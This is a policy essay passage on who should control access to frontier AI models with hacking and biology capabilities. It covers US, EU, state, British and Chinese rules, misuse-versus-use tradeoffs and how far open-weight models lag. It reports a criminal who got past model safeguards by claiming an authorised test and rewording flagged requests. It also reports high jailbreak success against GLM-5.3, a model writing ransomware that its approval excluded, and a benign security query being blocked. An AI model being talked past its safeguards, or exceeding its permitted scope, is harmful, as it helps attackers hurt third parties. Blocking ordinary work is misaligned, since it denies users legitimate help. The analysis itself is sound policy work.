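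Two of the House members who questioned Lutnick, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that vary by the developer's size. None of these requires a developer to vet its customers, though an auditor might examine any vetting it chose to do.

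After the July break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover the containment of models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a separate bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. None of the eleven AI bills that got through committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was still pending in December, so American developers' customer checks remain mostly voluntary.

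### Europe, the American states, Britain and China

| Place | Main rules | Customer checks | Use restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The Code lists them as an option | The Act bans some applications; the Code leaves other limits to developers |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Not required | Disclosure only |
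| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not required | Disclosure only |
| United Kingdom | No statute specific to frontier models | Not required | General criminal law |
| China | Rules on generative AI and synthetic media | Real-name checks required for many services | Providers must act against illegal use |

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Its examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users, then widening it as evidence comes in. A signatory can choose other measures, but it must keep the risks of its most capable models acceptable, so in practice it would have to vet users if that were the only way to do so. The AI Act separately bans certain applications, such as social scoring.

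The EU's AI Office can also demand information from developers and evaluate their models under two published articles of the Act. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this with the American order, under which access depends on a classified threshold. A published power is easier to challenge, but published rules can still be unclear. RUSI also points out that the Code doesn't define the "appropriate access" that developers should give outside evaluators.

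California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose any general restrictions on its use. The law doesn't require developers to vet customers, but it can make a promise to do so enforceable, because a developer that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

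New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar disclosure duties and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Congress could still override such state laws, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they want uniform national standards.

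Britain's AISI tests models before and after release under voluntary arrangements with developers, and its advice covers access safeguards such as identity checks. A developer that ignored the advice would not break any law written for frontier models.

China comes closest to a general duty to know the customer. Its rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, before letting them publish content. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal use to warn the user or restrict the service, and to keep records and report it.

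But these checks verify only a person's identity, so they don't show whether that person is a penetration tester or has permission to attack a network. Any adult with a registered phone number could pass. The checks also depend on the model being offered through a hosted service. Someone who downloads the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 can run the model without giving anyone their name.

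## The argument for restricted access and its objections

American law mostly leaves a developer free to restrict a dangerous model, release it to everyone or withhold it. The case for restricting it has five premises:

1. The model gives attackers real uplift towards serious harm.
2. The same capability has large benefits.
3. Vetting separates honest users from attackers well enough.
4. Attackers have no equally good substitute.
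5. Someone can be trusted to choose who gets access.

If all five conditions hold, restricted access is better than open release, which makes the model available to attackers, and better than withholding the model, which loses the benefits. If the model gives attackers no uplift, or they have an equal substitute, restriction burdens honest users without protecting anyone. If the benefits are small, withholding the model is simpler and safer.

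### How much harm the model adds

Fears about Claude Mythos Preview may have been exaggerated. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but no sudden jump in risk. His evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that he considers about as capable as Mythos. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

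After "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A hacker with an exploit for the Firefox browser, for example, also has to get people to visit a website that contains it.

GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened if Mythos had been open in April, because defenders had months to prepare for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), reports that members of Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders may not have fixed them all, but attackers with an open Mythos in April could have exploited any of them.

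Weaker models already help unskilled criminals. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers at OALABS, who obtained his working files, found that he often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. He carelessly edited his own résumé on the server he used for the attacks. One case can't show how common such crimes are, but this man would probably have achieved much less without the models.

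In biology, the premise that AI models could help attackers is based on tests and expert judgement rather than past attacks. But even a modest chance of such help matters when one successful attack could kill millions of people.

### What restriction costs honest users

Almost every measure against misuse also stops some good uses. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and measure it with two ratios:

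Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

The value ratio is the model's total harm divided by its total benefit. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm a measure prevents divided by the share of the benefit it removes. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a measure is worthwhile if the product is above 1, leaving aside the cost of running it.

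Withholding a model has a targetedness ratio of 1, because it stops all harmful and all beneficial use. Withholding is therefore better than open release only if the released model would do more harm than good. Well-targeted vetting can be worthwhile even for a model that would do much more good than harm.

Suppose people would use a model a million times for legitimate work worth $100 each time, and 100 times to do harm. If vetting would stop 80% of the misuses and 10% of the legitimate uses, the best policy depends on how much damage each misuse does.

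| Damage per misuse | Net value of open release | Net value of withholding | Net value of restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $90 million | $0 | $88 million |
| $1 million | $0 | $0 | $70 million |
| $10 million | −$900 million | $0 | −$110 million |

Restricted access is the best policy if each misuse does between $125,000 and $4.5 million of damage. Below that range, vetting costs more than it saves. Above it, the damage from misuses that get past vetting outweighs the remaining benefits, so the developer should withhold the model.

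Anderljung and Hazell consider restrictions on capabilities a blunt tool, because they apply long before any harm occurs, when the developer knows little about the context. They would generally prefer to limit the damage or punish the culprit afterwards. They argue that restrictions are warranted when later measures aren't enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be well targeted. A pandemic clearly meets the first two conditions. Hacking meets them less clearly, since companies can restore data from backups and the police can sometimes catch the hacker.

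The benefit lost can be substantial. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-6 Astra failed nearly all the proof-of-concept exploit tasks in OpenAI's test. Safeguards also block much milder work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security professional describes asking Claude in April for interesting patterns in the new configuration options of git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. Anthropic's system blocked the request.

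Anthropic approved the writer for dual-use security work a few days later, so vetting recovered most of the benefit. But Opus 4.7 then also wrote ransomware for the writer, even though the approval expressly excluded it. Anthropic has since replaced that version of its programme.

Preventing misuse can also make a technology more valuable to honest users. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it. But they also warn that shutting academics out of frontier models would make it harder for society to scrutinise those models. A developer that judges restrictions only by how much work its own customers lose would miss both effects.

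### Vetting that lets some attackers through

Some attackers will pass any check. That doesn't defeat the argument for restricted access, because open release admits all of them, but the amount of damage vetting prevents depends on which ones pass. Suppose 80 careless attackers and 20 skilled ones apply, and vetting stops all the careless ones and half of the skilled ones. It has stopped 90% of the attackers, but if each skilled attacker would do 50 times as much damage as a careless one, it has prevented only 54% of the damage.

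One reply is that skilled attackers need the model least. An intelligence service with good hackers may gain less from it than a beginner would, and only the harm that the model adds counts as uplift. This reply weakens as models improve, because a model that can take over a network by itself lets an expert attack many more targets at once.

Uren draws a more sceptical lesson from the man who hacked 14 companies. The man told the models he was conducting an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of the usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, which he got around by rewording his requests. Uren concludes that only the user's intent distinguishes legitimate security work from crime. This is a good argument against relying on filters, but it supports vetting, because the man had no real client and would at least have been asked for professional credentials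 or evidence of past work when applying for an offensive access tier.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Vetting the customers of a hosted model achieves little if attackers can download an equally good one. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing computer systems instead.

Estimates of the lag depend on the field and the method. AISI compared models on hacking tasks. The research group Epoch AI uses an index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate hacking index. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a comparison by the non-profit SaferAI that includes biology. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days until an open-weight model matches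 a closed model's earlier score.

| Source | Field | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| The Next Web | Hacking and biology | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

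A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability because the best models are improving quickly. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in the British and American government tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

GLM-5.3 came closer. Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it is good at building complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but none worked on Claude models with safeguards. Barry's less alarming estimate is a lag of six to seven months. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that lag puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right, since a model can be unusually good at one kind of hacking. Anthropic also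 has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of a free competitor.

The evidence on biology is thinner. In SaferAI's comparison, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. But someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practice, so an equally good model wouldn't necessarily make them equally dangerous.

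Developers of open-weight models can also limit their models' dangerous skills. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. It still did better than its predecessor, so even with the precautions, the release gave attackers a stronger tool. China has also proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or find vulnerabilities, which might slow future releases.

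### Time to patch, and for whom

A restriction can be useful even if it only delays attackers. AISI describes this delay as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. Critics reply that defenders without access gain nothing from it.

This is true of some weaknesses but not others. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, the browser's 200 million users can install the repair without access to Mythos. But no outside programme is likely to examine a hospital's badly configured server, so the hospital needs its own access or help from a security firm that has it.

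Delay is also less useful if repairs reach users slowly. Mozilla publishes its fixes before it ships them, and a published fix can reveal the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to attack six recent Firefox releases. With $1,000 of computing power, it could build an attack that read files on the computer of anyone who loaded a web page. Programmes that help defenders write more fixes may therefore also give attackers more fixes to work from until the updates arrive. Software makers could get more out of the head start by getting updates to users sooner.

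### Companies, governments or nobody

OpenAI thinks companies should choose users by published criteria, and wrote in April that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), proposes stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive capabilities, and rejects both unrestricted release and access for only a few selected organisations. Companies have practical advantages in controlling access because they see how customers use the model and can close an account quickly. A defender refused by one company can also apply to another.

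But a company that writes the criteria still decides who can use its model for defense. OpenAI's plan assigns access partly by "mission need" and "defensive impact", and it puts the financial sector first. That may be the right order, but water utilities had no say in it. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

The company also has a commercial interest in these decisions. It can attract large customers by offering them something their competitors can't get, and it may benefit from the prestige of a model too dangerous for general release. RUSI notes that some people saw the launch of Mythos as a publicity stunt. Vetting also makes it harder for rivals to copy a model through distillation. These motives are a good reason to let someone outside the company review refusals, though they don't show that the safety reasons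 are false.

A second view is that governments should decide who gets access. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that "government involvement will be required" to harness frontier models in the public interest. Most victims of an attack that shuts down a hospital have no contract with the AI company, but they can hold a government accountable by voting. Governments also hold criminal records and intelligence about front companies that AI developers cannot see.

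The June 2026 order shows the danger of this approach, because the American government used nationality as its test. A government answers to its own voters, not to hospitals abroad, and it may want the model's offensive capabilities for its own agencies. RUSI also warns that without a shared standard, each company must negotiate with the government alone. The government could shape what the company sells, and the company may not resist, because being a trusted partner helps it win contracts.

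Others think nobody should control access to such models. Howard (2023) makes this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm, so the only way to prevent misuse of a powerful model is to keep the full model from the public and offer a narrow service instead. But people inside the company would still have the full model, which would give them a great advantage over everyone else. If AI becomes powerful enough, Howard expects others to steal it or seek control of the organisations that have it. He writes that a board that licensed such models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

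Howard would regulate harmful applications and protect sensitive infrastructure, such as chemical laboratories. He would also let people everywhere study the models and build defences, because most people want to create and protect.

Howard's warning about power is the best argument for openness, and it applies to any company that keeps its strongest model for itself and a few partners. His confidence in the well-meaning majority is more convincing for software than for biology. Thousands of programmers can find and repair a flaw before most criminals use it, but one person who releases a pandemic virus can do harm that no number of well-meaning biologists could undo. Securing laboratories and DNA suppliers would help, but nearly all the suppliers in the 2023 test shipped the disguised virus fragments. Howard also says that controlling the spread of models is impossible, but the evidence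 since then suggests that developers can delay it by some months, which is useful if defenders are ready to act.

Restricted access is justified if the gatekeeper's mistakes and abuses would do less harm than open release or withholding the model, so the argument does not have to assume that the gatekeeper can be trusted. Rules can limit those mistakes and abuses. The most sensible arrangement is probably for a law to set the criteria for access, companies to apply them, and an independent body to hear appeals. RUSI suggests principles from information security that such a law could use, including giving users only the access they need and only for a limited time.

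### Small organisations, allies and poorer countries

OpenAI acknowledges in its action plan that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run advanced security models themselves, and it intends to reach them through security vendors and other trusted intermediaries. This is better than making a rural hospital apply for access itself, but the hospital still has to afford the vendor. A small security firm has the skills to use the model, but if it can't get approval, it may lose clients to larger competitors that can.

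OpenAI also promised to extend access to democratic allies over time, but the June order showed that the American government can cut allies off overnight. RUSI argues that such restrictions encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems and Thales has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

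American restrictions don't explain all of this. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, was announced in February, two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos. Price is another reason to choose an open-weight model. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. But if exclusion does increase demand for open-weight models, it will help produce the substitutes that make restriction useless.

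Open release would give the model to excluded defenders, but also to everyone who wants to attack them. A water utility that lacks the staff to use a hosted model could hardly run its own. The utility's situation is therefore a better argument for widening restricted access and paying for help than for releasing the weights.

### If an equal open model were six months away

Suppose everyone knew that an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear in six months. This is close to a real forecast. OpenAI announced Astra's broad release on 3 September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an equally capable open model between January and April 2027.

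The premise that attackers have no substitute would then hold only for a limited time. OpenAI would still be wrong to release Astra's weights today, because that would give attackers six extra months to exploit unrepaired software. But the restriction should become a staged release with a known end, and OpenAI and Anthropic should change how they vet defenders.

The benefits of access would become more urgent, so slow decisions and false rejections would do more harm. A two-week review, Anthropic's target for its main offensive tier, would use up a thirteenth of the available time. Anthropic also requires small firms without recognised credentials to have been registered for at least a year, which would exclude a new firm for the whole period.

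Vetting could also become less strict as the open model's release approaches. An attacker wrongly admitted in the fifth month gets the capability only a month early, while a flaw that a defender fixes that month stays fixed after the release. Developers should therefore admit more defenders each month, starting with the defensive tiers, but keep monitoring closely because an attack may take only hours.

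Once the open model was available, Astra would give most attackers little extra help, and strict controls on it would mainly burden honest users. Some controls might still be useful against beginners. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a three-trillion-parameter-class model, which is far too large to run on an ordinary computer, so some criminals would find a hosted model more convenient.

Restricting access for only six months would also give whoever decides who gets access less of the lasting power that Howard fears, unless each new model is restricted in turn. But the order in which defenders get access would matter more, and there would be no time to set up a new public body. Companies would have to run the process, publish their priorities, and submit refusals to quick outside review.

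In biology, a six-month head start would produce few finished defences, however many researchers had access. Governments could use the time better by tightening the screening of DNA orders. They could also press the open model's developer to remove dangerous biological data from its training, much as Moonshot did with hacking data.

A real developer wouldn't know when an open rival will appear. If it restricts its model, it can still relax the restriction later, but if it releases the weights because it expects a rival and the forecast is wrong, it can't take them back. A developer that wants to release its model also has a motive to believe that rivals are close, so it should get the forecast from someone else.
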